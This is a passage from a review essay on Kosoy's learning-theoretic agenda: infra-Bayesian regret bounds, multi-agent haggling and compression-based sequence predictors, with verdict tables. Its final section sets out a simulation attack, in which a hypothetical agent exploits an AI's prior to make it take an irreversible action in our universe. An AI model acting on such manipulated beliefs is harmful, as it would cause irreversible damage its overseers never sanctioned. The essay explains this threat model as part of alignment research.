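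| How the coefficient shrinks | Upper bound on regret | Over a million rounds | Lower bound on regret | Over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | Does not apply | – |
| As $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 31,600 | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 |
| As $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | 100,000 | $T^{3/4}$ | 31,600 |

The bounds separate what is learnable from what isn't, but they are too far apart to give the exact speed of learning. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the estimates are good enough, then regret grows no faster than $T$ raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can achieve this. The condition on estimates matters only for infinite hypothesis classes, because the market works for every finite class when the number of possible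 outcomes is finite.

### Two applications

For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the theory replaces the factor $D_Z^2$ in the regret bound with $D_Z$. This lowers the bound by a factor of ten for a ten-dimensional class and matches the known rate for ordinary linear bandits.

The other application is to robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action lead to a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. The learner plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each and returns to the start after every episode. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. The best earlier bound grew faster with $T$, as $T^{2/3}$.

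However, the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. After adjusting for the different reward scales, it is better than the other bound only when $T$ exceeds roughly $S^7A$. With four actions, this is 40 million episodes for ten states and about five billion for 20 states.

Credal sets can have infinitely many shapes, so the proof replaces each robust process with a simplified one. For every step and state, the simplified process keeps only one recommended action and one inequality, which puts a lower bound on the immediate reward plus a score for the next state. Appel and Kosoy show that every robust process can be simplified this way, and that a learner that does well against the simplified process also does well against the original. Inequalities, which caused so much trouble in the thesis, are therefore manageable when there are few states and actions.

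Neither work deals with computing time. The market algorithm updates a bettor for every hypothesis in every round, and the learner solves an optimisation problem over the whole class to choose its actions. This is infeasible for classes as large as the agenda eventually requires. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any fast algorithm achieves regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ in robust Markov decision processes. A fast algorithm exists for a related game, but it requires the learner to see its opponent's moves, which makes little sense when the opponent represents everything the learner doesn't understand.

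### Against the 2023 directions

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed four directions for this work, including finding an infra-Bayesian version of the eluder dimension, which gives upper bounds on regret for many classes. Kosoy later added the note "We did even better" to the article. I think the note is fair, because the decision-estimation coefficient also gives lower bounds and therefore identifies unlearnable classes.

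Another goal was to extend the bandit results to reinforcement learning, ideally with a theorem that includes earlier results by Tian and colleagues on unknown games. The bound for robust Markov decision processes does this for worlds that reset after each episode. It doesn't cover an agent that acts without resets, the case that matters most for traps.

Neither paper addresses the remaining two directions, which were to analyse the computing time that learning requires and to study infradistributions more general than credal sets. As a result, the learning theorems don't use the update rule that distinguishes infra-Bayesianism from older theories of imprecise probability. The algorithms instead discard hypotheses or move money between bettors.

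Appel and Kosoy published their paper in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a leading peer-reviewed venue in the field. Publication there is good evidence that specialists outside AI safety consider the theorems correct and interesting, but weaker evidence of the paper's relevance to alignment, which COLT reviewers don't have to judge.

### A first implementation

In 2026 a team from SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards. They tested it on problems with no changing state. A workshop at a reinforcement-learning conference accepted their paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites the 2020 sequence and the 2023 agenda but neither of the works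 with regret bounds.

In their most informative experiment, one lever gives a reward 70% of the time and another 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead prepares for the worst case. When 99% of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that wrongly believed 99% of worlds were safe suffered one in 65% of runs, but a Bayesian with the correct belief did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct belief.

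The infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism protected it from the danger but greatly reduced its performance when the danger was rare. The result depends on how wrong the Bayesian agent's beliefs are, so the experiment doesn't show that infra-Bayesian agents are better in general.

Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, partly because of how regret is defined. In another of their tests, one lever's chance of paying can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 in each round, and the other's anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The agent always pulls the second lever, even after the first has paid better for a long time. Its regret compared with the best lever in hindsight can therefore keep growing forever. By Kosoy's definition it has no regret, because no strategy can guarantee more than a 0.4 chance of payment in each round.

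### The password game

The password game, in which the agent gets no reward until it types the right string of bits, shows that some regret bounds are impossible even in a single, fully predictable world. It rules out the bound Kosoy first hoped for, which would have grown as fixed powers of the length $K$ of the world's description, the distance $D$ between its states, and the time $T$, with the power of $T$ below one.

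Suppose the password has 20 bits and every keystroke after it earns a dollar. In the time it takes to try half of the candidates, a player who knows the password earns almost $10.5 million. A learner has to try the candidates one by one. It has a 50% chance of finding the password in that time, and when it does, it finds it halfway through on average. It therefore expects to earn a quarter of the money, which leaves a regret of about $7.9 million.

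Suppose the bound were $\sqrt{KDT}$. With 180 bits for the rules, 20 bits for the password and a distance of 40 keystrokes between states, the bound would be about 290,000. The actual regret is 27 times that. Multiplying the bound by 27 would fix this case, but with a 40-bit password the same calculation gives a regret more than 26,000 times the original bound. Bounds with other fixed powers also fail, but at longer passwords.

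The game is hard because the agent gets no feedback along the way. If the screen showed whether each bit was right, the agent would make about ten mistakes before it knew the whole password. Theorems about ordinary Markov decision processes avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can see the state, but an agent in the real world usually has to infer the relevant state from its history. About 40 hidden states are enough to describe the 20-bit game, and a regret bound based on the number of hidden states would fail in the same way.

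Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that Ronca and De Giacomo avoid this by assuming that random behaviour has a good chance of reaching every state. The password game doesn't meet this assumption, because random typing succeeds only about once in a million attempts. She considers the assumption too restrictive for a general theory, but a useful place to start.

Her proposed remedy, *epistemic regret*, changes the learner's benchmark. An agent can represent its ignorance of the password as a million hypotheses, one for each string, or as a single hypothesis under which the password is random. Both lead to the same predictions and the same best strategy, which is to search. But the regret is in the millions in the first case, where the agent is compared with an agent that knows the password, and zero in the second, where it is compared with one that doesn't.

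An agent can learn patterns efficiently, such as the rules of a game, but it can only guess at noise, such as a password. To separate the two, Kosoy takes a nearly shortest description of the world and divides it into a program, which holds the patterns, and the data that the program runs on, which holds the noise. The length of the shortest suitable program is called the *sophistication* of the description, and she hopes for a regret bound that depends mainly on this length.

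Nobody has proved such a bound. The division also depends on how close in length the description must be to the shortest one, and Kosoy only suggests how to choose that tolerance. I think the change of standard is reasonable, since no method could find a random password faster. But it makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds, because an agent that stays locked out for years could still have no epistemic regret.

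### When the other players are learning too

Infra-Bayesianism treats the world as an adversary, so it fits two-player zero-sum games, where each player can treat the other as the adversary because one's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, a player can guarantee an average of zero by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. If both players have low regret, each averages at least about zero in the long run, and neither can average much more because their earnings sum to zero.

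The regret bounds make this argument rigorous for average payoffs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also says that the players converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. This doesn't follow from the average payoffs, because two players who alternate between matching and not matching in a fixed pattern also average zero, although either could exploit the other. The article calls the result straightforward but gives no proof.

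Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits handle small zero-sum games well, and their regret doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has. When there is a clear gap, Kosoy's thesis gives a better bound in the long run, because regret grows only with $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of rounds. But the bound also grows as the number of pairs of moves to the power 17/3. With three moves per player and a gap of 1, this factor is about 255,000, so the new bound becomes smaller than the old one only after some 20 trillion rounds, ignoring constants.

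The theory is much less developed for interactions that aren't zero-sum, which most aren't. The most detailed proposal is *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* (2024), which Hanna Gabor wrote as a MATS scholar by expanding a draft of Kosoy's. In it, each player has a list of hypotheses about how the others behave. The player acts on the hypothesis that guarantees the highest payoff until something contradicts it, then moves to the next best.

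In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Both players start with the optimistic hypothesis that the other will put up with exploitation, so both betray. This soon disproves their hypotheses, and they try slightly less ambitious ones. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, they may both end up with hypotheses under which they cooperate almost all the time. If one lowers its demands much faster, it may settle for a payoff of 1.

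Gabor proves a guarantee for each player separately. If any hypothesis on a player's list is true, the player's average payoff approaches or exceeds what that hypothesis guarantees as the planning horizon grows. The shortfall is at most $3(1-\gamma)|H|M^2R$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses, $M$ is the largest number of states in any of them, and $R$ is the range of rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, with 100 hypotheses of up to ten states each, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 once the horizon reaches 900,000 rounds. Gabor also shows that the list can grow with the horizon, so that the player eventually learns any hypothesis of the permitted kind.

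Those hypotheses must be *sharp*, meaning they specify which replies are possible but not how likely each one is, so a single observation can disprove them. They must also be *resettable*, meaning the player can always return to the starting state. This excludes a grim opponent who never forgives a betrayal, one of the most familiar examples in the theory of repeated games.

The guarantee does not cover cooperation, which is the subject of Gabor's conjectures. One concerns games with only one efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. She expects the players to find this outcome if they give enough weight to "password hypotheses", under which the others will cooperate once the player has made a particular sequence of moves. Long passwords made learning hopeless in the earlier game, but here a variety of them gives the players many chances to start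 cooperating at the same moment. Her other main conjecture is that in games between two players, either they will end up near an efficient outcome or one of them will get only what it could have guaranteed alone.

With three players, even the informal argument fails. In one of Gabor's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each demand 1, 2 or 3. They get what they demand if the demands are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both demand 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. All three start at 3 and lower their demands together, so Alice and Bob stop at 2, although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for everyone.

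Kosoy later reviewed *Infra-Bayesian Haggling*, acknowledging that she was hardly impartial. She thought the idea might be key to understanding groups of agents, but wrote that there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present". She reported that every two-player game has at least one efficient outcome of the kind Gabor describes, though this doesn't show that learners would reach it. She said she didn't know whether the result holds for more players.

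The 2023 article suggests a different approach for agents that are exact copies of each other. Each copy can treat the others as perfect predictors of its own behaviour, as in Newcomb's problem, and so choose the policy that is best for all of them on average. But a hypothesis describing such a world needs infinitely many states to represent the agent's whole policy. Finding a class of these hypotheses that an agent can learn efficiently is still an open problem.

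### Verdicts

| Target | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A regret bound for an infra-Bayesian version of linear bandits | Proved | Kosoy's thesis, improved by Appel and Kosoy |
| A measure of which infra-Bayesian hypothesis classes are learnable | Proved | The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient exceeds the 2023 target, though the exact rates remain open |
| Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning | Partly proved | Covers short lists of states and actions, in worlds that reset |
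| The computing time that infra-Bayesian learning requires | Not begun | Both works leave it open |
| Learning guarantees for infradistributions beyond credal sets | Not begun | Both works use only credal sets |
| A regret bound that grows modestly with description length and distance between states | Refuted | The password game |
| A bound on epistemic regret | Conjectured | Kosoy has suggested its form |
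| Convergence of learners in zero-sum games | Partly proved | Average payoffs converge, but nobody has published a proof for strategies |
| Efficient outcomes among learners in other games | Conjectured | Gabor's theorems cover each player's own payoff, and her argument for cooperation is informal |

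## Efficient prediction as a substitute for Occam's razor

Infra-Bayesian learners now have regret bounds, but their algorithms are too slow for hypothesis classes as large as the agenda needs. Kosoy hopes to solve this by replacing the Solomonoff prior with a frugal universal prior, which has not yet been found. Like the Solomonoff prior, it must favour short descriptions and be rich enough for the real world, but it must also allow fast learning and planning.

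If secure ciphers exist, no fast predictor does well on all short, fast programs, so a frugal prior can't include every short program, even with a time limit on each. A good cipher is a short, fast program whose output looks random to anyone without its secret key. Solomonoff induction would soon find the key, since it tries every program, but a fast predictor that found it would have broken the cipher. Kosoy proposes admitting only hypotheses that can be built from simpler ones with a few fixed operations, chosen to keep learning and planning fast. She calls the search for such operations compositional learning.

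The lack of such a prior causes the gap between theory and practical algorithms, which Kosoy conceded in April 2026 was the most serious criticism of the LTA. Her thesis and the best result on robust reinforcement learning concern the models she dismissed as toys, which are linear bandits and Markov decision processes with few states.

### Three early languages

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* put forward three candidate languages for building hypotheses.

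*Compositional polytope decision processes* combine small Markov decision processes by placing them side by side if they don't interact, or stacking them if they run at different speeds, as when a robot changes rooms a few times a day but moves its arm many times a minute. A computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. With 100 non-interacting objects of ten states each, for example, planning for each object separately means handling 1,000 states instead of $10^{100}$, though most things in the real world do interact. In 2023 there were no regret bounds for these processes, so they covered planning in a known world but not learning about an unknown one.

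*String machines* describe an automaton by a diagram of how its parts fit together rather than by a list of its states, which can be much longer. For example, a machine that reads a string of bits and reports whether the 20th bit from the end was a 1 needs about a million states, although the rule fits on one line. The unrestricted version of the language can express any computer program, which makes it too powerful for efficient prediction. Ali Cataltepe, mentored by Kosoy, worked on restricting it, and the two proved what they call elementary results on the running time and expressive power of part of the language. Learning algorithms for string machines were still on the 2023 list of things to study.

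The third candidate was infra-Bayesian logic. The only version with a complete definition in 2023 seemed less natural for describing the worlds an agent acts in.

By then, work on these languages had not produced any theorems about efficient learning. Kosoy's first such theorems came in 2026, from a different approach and for an easier task.

### When several answers may be right

A rule about the world often only partly determines what happens next. Physics limits how quickly a car can speed up, but it doesn't determine whether the driver will press the pedal. In Python, only another "=" can follow "2=" at the start of a file, but many symbols can follow "2==". One could also assign each possibility a probability. But when the driver's habits keep changing, it isn't clear what those probabilities would mean, and they may be much harder to learn than the list of possibilities.

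*Ambiguous online learning*, which Kosoy presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, is a theory of how to learn such partial rules. Each hypothesis gives a set of permitted labels for every situation, and the learner also answers with a set. If the learner answers $\alpha$ in situation $x$, the label $y$ occurs, and the true rule permits the labels $h^*(x)$, the answer is correct when

$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

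The learner therefore makes a mistake if it leaves out the label that occurs or includes one that the rule forbids, so it can't succeed by always naming every label.

In ordinary prediction, the worst-case number of mistakes over $N$ rounds either stays below some constant or grows in proportion to $N$, depending on the hypothesis class. Kosoy proved that ambiguous learning has a third possibility, growth roughly proportional to $\sqrt{N}$.

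To see where the square root comes from, imagine an unlimited supply of buttons that each light a red or a green lamp. One special button always lights the green lamp, but the learner isn't told which button it is. An adversary chooses the button for each press and, if the button is ordinary, the colour. If the learner answers "red or green" for the special button, it is wrong, but the outcome doesn't reveal the mistake because green was one of its answers. If it answers "green" for an ordinary button, the adversary can light the red lamp.

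In a run of 10,000 presses, a sensible learner answers "red or green" for each button until that button has lit the green lamp 100 times. After that it answers "green", unless the button has ever lit the red lamp. It makes at most 100 unnoticed mistakes on the special button. Each mistake on an ordinary button takes at least 101 presses, so it makes at most 99 of those. Kosoy's lower bound implies that an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least 100 mistakes.

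This weakens the case for Occam's razor, because a short description still helps the learner, but far less than in ordinary prediction. In ordinary prediction, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses can take a majority vote. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes. With 1,000 buttons, an adversary can force 999 mistakes over a million presses. For larger classes, Kosoy's upper bound grows as the square root of the product of the number of rounds, $N$, and the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With 50-bit hypotheses and a million rounds, the bound is about 7,000 mistakes, ignoring constants, compared with 50 in ordinary prediction.

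The same three rates were already known from a problem called apple tasting, in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it. Kosoy proved that every apple-tasting problem translates into an ambiguous one with the same optimal number of mistakes, so her theory also explains the older result.

It does little to reduce computing time, though. One of Kosoy's two algorithms keeps a weight for every hypothesis when the class is finite, and the other has to solve a hard combinatorial problem for every possible answer. The theorems also assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly right, and she reports that the usual methods for removing this assumption don't seem to work here. She leaves open the case in which each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions. Extending the theory to that case would bring it closer to infra-Bayesianism.

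### Counting the simple sequences

Stringology is the part of computer science that deals with long strings of symbols, including how to search and compress them. Kosoy applied it to one of the simplest learning tasks, in which a predictor guesses each symbol of a sequence before seeing it. Kosoy wants the number of wrong guesses to be proportional to the complexity of the sequence, up to powers of the logarithm of its length. The predictor's memory use should also depend mainly on the complexity, and each guess should take time polynomial in that memory.

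The ideal measure of a sequence's complexity would be the length of the shortest program that prints it, but no computer can calculate that. Kosoy's measures are meant as tractable substitutes. Her first theorem shows that, with unlimited computing time, a predictor that makes few mistakes exists exactly when few sequences are simple under the measure.

The proof in one direction uses a vote. The predictor lists every simple sequence that fits the symbols so far and guesses the most popular next symbol. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the list, so if there are $2^{50}$ simple sequences of the right length, it makes at most 50 mistakes. In the other direction, a sequence can be reconstructed from the predictor and a record of its mistakes. If the mistakes are few, the record is short, and there are only so many short records, so a predictor can make few mistakes on only a limited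 number of sequences.

The vote is a form of Occam's razor, but listing $2^{50}$ sequences is infeasible. The rest of the series is about finding measures that let us compute the vote without listing them all.

### Thue–Morse by hand

Her warm-up measure is the size of an automaton that reads a symbol's position, written in some base, and outputs the symbol. An automaton with no input eventually repeats itself, so its output is easy to predict. Giving it the position allows much more interesting sequences.

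A standard example is the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins

$$0110\,1001\,1001\,0110\ldots$$

Each new half is the previous part with every 0 and 1 swapped. Counting positions from 0, the symbol is 1 if the position has an odd number of 1s in binary. Position 13 is 1101 in binary, which has three 1s, so the symbol there is 1. An automaton needs only two states to compute the symbol, because it only has to keep track of whether it has read an odd or an even number of 1s.

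Kosoy's algorithm for such sequences, HDP, is given the base but not the automaton. In base 2, it cuts the sequence into blocks of 2, 4, 8 symbols and so on, and stores every distinct block. To predict the next symbol, it searches for stored blocks that match the part of the current block seen so far. It starts with short blocks and moves to longer ones until none match, then takes a vote among the matching blocks of the last length that had any.

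On the first 16 symbols, with ties going to 0, HDP makes four mistakes, at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. At position 8 it has processed only one block of eight symbols, 01101001, so it predicts a repeat of that block and guesses 0. The symbol is 1, because the second block is the first with its symbols swapped. HDP predicts the remaining seven symbols correctly. For example, at position 14 the current block of four has started with 01, and the only known block of four that starts this way is 0110, so HDP guesses 1.

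HDP continues to make one mistake each time the sequence doubles in length, which comes to 20 mistakes in just over a million symbols.

The general theorem bounds the number of mistakes HDP makes at $O(km\log(m+1)(\log n)^2)$ for a sequence of $n$ symbols that an automaton with $m$ states can generate in base $k$, where the $O$ omits a constant factor. For a million symbols of Thue–Morse, the formula gives about 2,500 mistakes, far more than HDP actually makes. The dependence on the base is a more serious weakness, because the number of states can change drastically from one base to another, and nothing about a real sequence of observations indicates which base to use.

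### Copying from the past

A *straight-line program* does not require choosing a base. It builds a string by joining shorter strings, each of which it defines once and can reuse. For "abracadabra", one rule defines X as "abra" and another defines the whole word as X, c, a, d, X. The two rules contain nine entries, compared with the word's 11 letters. The savings can grow exponentially. For the Fibonacci word, each string is the previous string followed by the one before that, and a program with 20 entries produces 144 symbols.

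Finding the smallest such program is difficult, so Kosoy instead uses LZ77, a closely related compression method from the 1970s on which ZIP files are based. LZ77 cuts a sequence into pieces, each either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something earlier in the sequence. The number of pieces is never more than the size of the smallest straight-line program, and is smaller by at most a logarithmic factor.

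Her algorithm, LZP, treats the current piece as a copy whose source it doesn't know. Every earlier place where the same symbols occur gets a vote, and it votes for the symbol that came next there. If the guess is wrong, at least half of the voters were wrong and drop out. There are fewer than $n$ voters at the start of a piece, so LZP makes at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes before only correct sources remain, plus one on the first symbol of the piece. With $m$ pieces, this gives

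$$\text{mistakes}\le m(1+\log_2 n).$$

This is the main theorem of the first paper. The proof shows that LZP saves computation by taking a vote among at most $n$ places in the past rather than among a vast number of possible sequences. LZP also stores only the compressed history and works on it without decompressing it, using a data structure that Dominik Kempa and Tomasz Kociumaka published in 2023.

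The table shows both algorithms applied to the Thue–Morse sequence. The numbers of pieces are upper limits, which hold because each doubling of the sequence copies two earlier blocks.

| Symbols | Automaton states | LZ77 pieces, at most | HDP's mistakes | Cap on LZP's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 220 |
| 1,048,576 | 2 | 40 | 20 | 840 |

For 16 symbols, the cap on LZP's errors is useless, and the algorithm does perform badly. A count by hand gives between 7 and 11 wrong guesses, depending on how LZP guesses when it has no voters or a tie. Random guessing would average eight. Sixteen symbols are too few for LZP to find a structure that HDP is designed to look for. At a million symbols, LZP's error rate is below 0.1%.

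Kosoy writes that, as far as she knows, nobody had used LZ77 for prediction before. Earlier predictors used a related method, LZ78, which splits even the most regular sequence into at least about $\sqrt{n}$ pieces. She compares LZP with a predictor that Meir Feder, Neri Merhav and Michael Gutman published in 1992. On highly regular sequences, her bound grows as $(\log n)^2$, which is about 400 for a million symbols. Theirs grows as $n/\sqrt{\log n}$, or about 220,000, and counts only the extra mistakes compared with a limited class of predictors. For such sequences, this is a large improvement on a well-studied problem.

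### Patterns with gaps

LZ77 finds patterns only in neighbouring symbols. If two unrelated sequences are interleaved, one at the even positions and the other at the odd positions, LZ77 can copy a long stretch only where both happen to repeat together.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) addresses such patterns by having the automaton read the digits of the position in the opposite order, starting with the last. Positions that share the digits read first are then evenly spaced, such as every eighth position, instead of next to each other. The paper gives an algorithm for this case that makes $O(km\log(km)\log n)$ mistakes and uses little memory.

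This measure again depends on the base, so she generalised it to *arithmetic repetition complexity* (ARC), the size of the smallest set of equations that determines the sequence. Each equation either specifies a single symbol or sets one evenly spaced series of symbols equal to another, with earlier symbols determining later ones.

Thue–Morse needs at most five equations, however long it is. Writing $x_t$ for the symbol at position $t$, they are:

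- $x_0=0$
- $x_1=1$
- $x_{2t}=x_t$ for $t\ge 1$
- $x_{4t+1}=x_{2t+1}$ for $t\ge 1$
- $x_{4t+3}=x_t$ for $t\ge 0$

Since 13 is $4\times3+1$, $x_{13}=x_7$, and since 7 is $4\times1+3$, $x_7=x_1=1$. Interleaved sequences can be described in the same way. If Thue–Morse fills the even positions and a sequence with ten equations fills the odd ones, doubling the spacings gives 15 equations for the combined sequence.

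ARC is never larger than the number of LZ77 pieces, so it covers everything that LZP can exploit and more. The paper's main theorem is that a polynomial-time predictor makes

$$O(\mathrm{ARC}(u)\cdot\log|u|)$$

mistakes on any sequence $u$ of length $|u|$. The algorithm adapts a method that Nirmit Joshi and colleagues developed for learners with several acceptable answers, a problem close to Kosoy's work on ambiguity.

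The drawback is that Kosoy has no useful bound on how much memory the predictor needs, so it may have to store the whole history even when a few equations would describe it. She doesn't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

She also defined *zipline programs*, which resemble straight-line programs but interleave strings instead of joining them. For example, interleaving "ace" with "bdf" gives "abcdef". These programs may be too expressive for her methods. The best conversion she found from zipline programs to arithmetic equations introduces a factor that grows as the cube root of the length and is about 250 for a million symbols. It is not known whether that factor is necessary.

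### Giving up patterns to gain speed

Kosoy (2026) recovered the small memory in the next paper, *Stringological sequence prediction III*, by restricting zipline programs. Their rules must form layers. All the rules in a layer must interleave the same number of strings, and that number must come from a short list chosen in advance. The complexity of a sequence is then the number of rules in the widest layer.

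If the list contains only 2 and 3, the predictor has to cover spacings such as 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12, but never 5 or 7. It keeps a table for each of these spacings and combines the tables' forecasts by a weighted vote. The main theorem shows that, for any fixed list, the number of mistakes and the memory used are both at most the complexity, up to logarithmic factors. On suitably regular sequences, the total running time is nearly proportional to the sequence's length.

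A longer list allows more kinds of pattern but needs more memory. A list containing only 2 gives 20 spacings below a million. Adding 3 raises the number to 142, and adding 5 as well raises it to 506. The bound on memory grows exponentially with the length of the list. Kosoy leaves open whether any algorithm can combine ARC's expressive power with this one's efficiency.

The next table compares the mistake bounds on the first 1,048,576 symbols of Thue–Morse. In the formulas, $m$ is the complexity, $k$ is the base, $\sigma$ is the number of different symbols and $r$ is the largest number on the list. All logarithms are to base 2.

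| Measure of complexity | Value for Thue–Morse | Mistake bound | Bound without its constant | Small memory proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton states, first digit first | 2 | $km\log(m+1)(\log n)^2$ | 2,500 | Yes |
| LZ77 pieces | At most 40 | $m\log n$ | 800 | Yes |
| Automaton states, last digit first | 2 | $km\log(km)\log n$ | 160 | Yes |
| Arithmetic equations | At most 5 | $m\log n$ | 100 | No |
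| Width of a layered zipline program | At most 2 | $r\log r\,(m+\sigma)\log(r(m+\sigma))\log n\log(rn)$ | 10,000 | Yes |

HDP's bound is over a hundred times the number of mistakes it actually makes here, so the bounds reflect how tight the proofs are more than which algorithm would do best.

### From regular sequences to the real world

All three papers concern sequences with no randomness. Kosoy defends the setting by pointing out that intelligence tests also ask people to continue deterministic patterns. It is also worth studying because earlier methods handle it poorly. Context-tree weighting, for instance, is efficient and has strong guarantees for some random processes, but it typically predicts only periodic deterministic sequences well. Kosoy's algorithms can learn far richer patterns, but they have no useful guarantee when there is noise.

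If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, always guessing heads gives about 100,000 mistakes in a million tosses. Standard estimates from compression theory imply that LZ77 would cut the results into more than 20,000 pieces, so the theorem's upper bound on LZP's mistakes exceeds 400,000. LZP may make fewer mistakes than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The same problem arises with text. When a reader asked in 2026 how well LZP predicts text, Kosoy said she hadn't tried it, but that the size of the compressed text would give a good idea of what to expect. She added that any decent text predictor would have to model random processes. For a million characters, the bound is informative only if the copied pieces average more than 21 characters. If they averaged ten, the bound would be 2.1 million mistakes, more than the number of characters.

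The measures also detect only repetition. A short program can print the digits of pi, so Solomonoff induction would learn to predict them, but nobody knows of any repetition in those digits that LZP could use. This doesn't refute the approach, because a frugal prior can leave out some programs, as the example of ciphers shows. But "rich enough for the real world" remains an assumption, and the papers test it only on sequences that mathematicians invented.

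The prediction setting also lacks actions and rewards. A predictor's mistakes don't affect what comes next, whereas an agent has to choose what to observe and plan for the consequences. The frugal universal prior was also supposed to make planning feasible, which a good predictor doesn't automatically do.

Kosoy acknowledges that deterministic prediction is a toy setting, but she sees no barrier in principle to going much further and has concrete leads for random processes and reward-seeking agents. The second and third papers widened the range of patterns but did not take up either extension. She plans to continue with more powerful languages, then robust reinforcement learning, then metacognitive agents, and finally agents whose hypotheses describe the whole universe. At that point, she says, the theory would arguably have solved "inner alignment", the problem of making sure that a trained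 AI pursues the goal its designers intended. The three papers belong to the first stage of this plan, and the absence of a known barrier is weak evidence about stages that nobody has worked out yet.

She suggests three uses for the results. The most modest is to model reasoning by Occam's razor more realistically than AIXI does, and they already do this for prediction. Her complexity measures might also help explain which patterns neural networks learn easily. Researchers could test this by experiment, and a positive result would connect the agenda to existing AI systems much sooner than her main plan would. The most ambitious use is a practical way to build AI without deep learning, but there is no evidence yet that the results can provide one.

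The series weakens the criticism that Kosoy found most serious, because the agenda now has algorithms that a computer can run, with proven guarantees on an expressive class of patterns. The algorithms still have no demonstrated practical use. The work may speed up, because AI systems now do part of it. Kosoy discloses that AI models wrote most of the first and third papers, apart from the introductions, from her notes, which contained the algorithms and proof sketches. For the third paper, they also corrected minor errors in the notes and filled in technical details. She reviewed everything and takes responsibility for it.

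### Verdicts

| Target | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Possible mistake bounds when several answers may be right | Proved | *Ambiguous online learning*, for finite sets of labels and a true hypothesis in the class |
| Efficient prediction of deterministic sequences with short compositional descriptions | Proved | LZP for straight-line programs, and the layered zipline predictor for spaced patterns |
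| The same efficiency for everything ARC can describe | Partly proved | Polynomial time and few mistakes, but no useful bound on memory |
| Fast planning in a compositional language | Partly proved | Polytope decision processes allow it, with only two ways to combine parts |
| Efficient prediction of random processes with compositional structure | Conjectured | Kosoy reports leads, and the three papers have no theorem on it |
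| A frugal universal prior for agents that learn from rewards | Conjectured | Kosoy has stated the requirements and a route from her sequence predictors |

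## Values, physics and the proposed alignment method

A better prior would help an agent learn faster, but it wouldn't determine what the agent should value or how it could learn its user's values. Kosoy's answers contain many more conjectures than theorems. They begin with Problem 4, which is that AIXI gives itself a privileged place in its own hypotheses.

### Why the agent's point of view misleads it

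AIXI's hypotheses are programs that generate the agent's inputs. The laws of physics can't do this alone, so a program based on physics also needs *bridge rules*, which locate the agent in the universe and translate, for example, the state of quantum fields into the pixels of its camera. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, suspect that the bridge rules take more bits to write down than the laws. If so, a preference for short programs favours worlds in which the agent's inputs are easy to find, as well as worlds with simple laws.

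This leads to strange beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. This event is complicated in terms of particles and fields but simple in terms of the agent's inputs, because every pixel turns black. A hypothesis under which the laws of physics change when every pixel turns black might be only 20 bits longer than the same hypothesis without the exception. It would start with about a millionth of the other's weight, which is far too much for such an implausible hypothesis, and nothing the agent saw before the towel landed could lower that share.

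AIXI also can't reason about its own origins, because it treats its existence as given rather than as something to explain. People count the fact that evolution explains their existence as evidence for the theory, and they use the same theory to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics.

The most dangerous consequence is the simulation attack that Christiano described. In Kosoy and Appel's version, a powerful AI called Kappa operates in our universe, while an agent called Mu lives in a hypothetical universe and wants to influence ours. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings in a way that makes Kappa's inputs very easy to locate. Suppose the bridge rules take 500 bits in the real universe but only 100 in Mu's, and the two hypotheses are otherwise equally long. Kappa then starts with odds of about $10^{120}$ to one that it is in the simulation. Both hypotheses predict the same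 inputs, so experience doesn't change the odds. Mu then chooses a moment to make the simulation diverge from reality, rewarding Kappa for some irreversible action. The real Kappa, convinced that it is in the simulation, takes that action in our universe.

The attack works even if Mu doesn't exist, as long as Kappa concludes that such an agent would behave this way. To conclude this, Kappa has to predict Mu's motives in some detail, so the attack threatens only an AI that is very good at reasoning about hypothetical universes.

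### From inputs to computations

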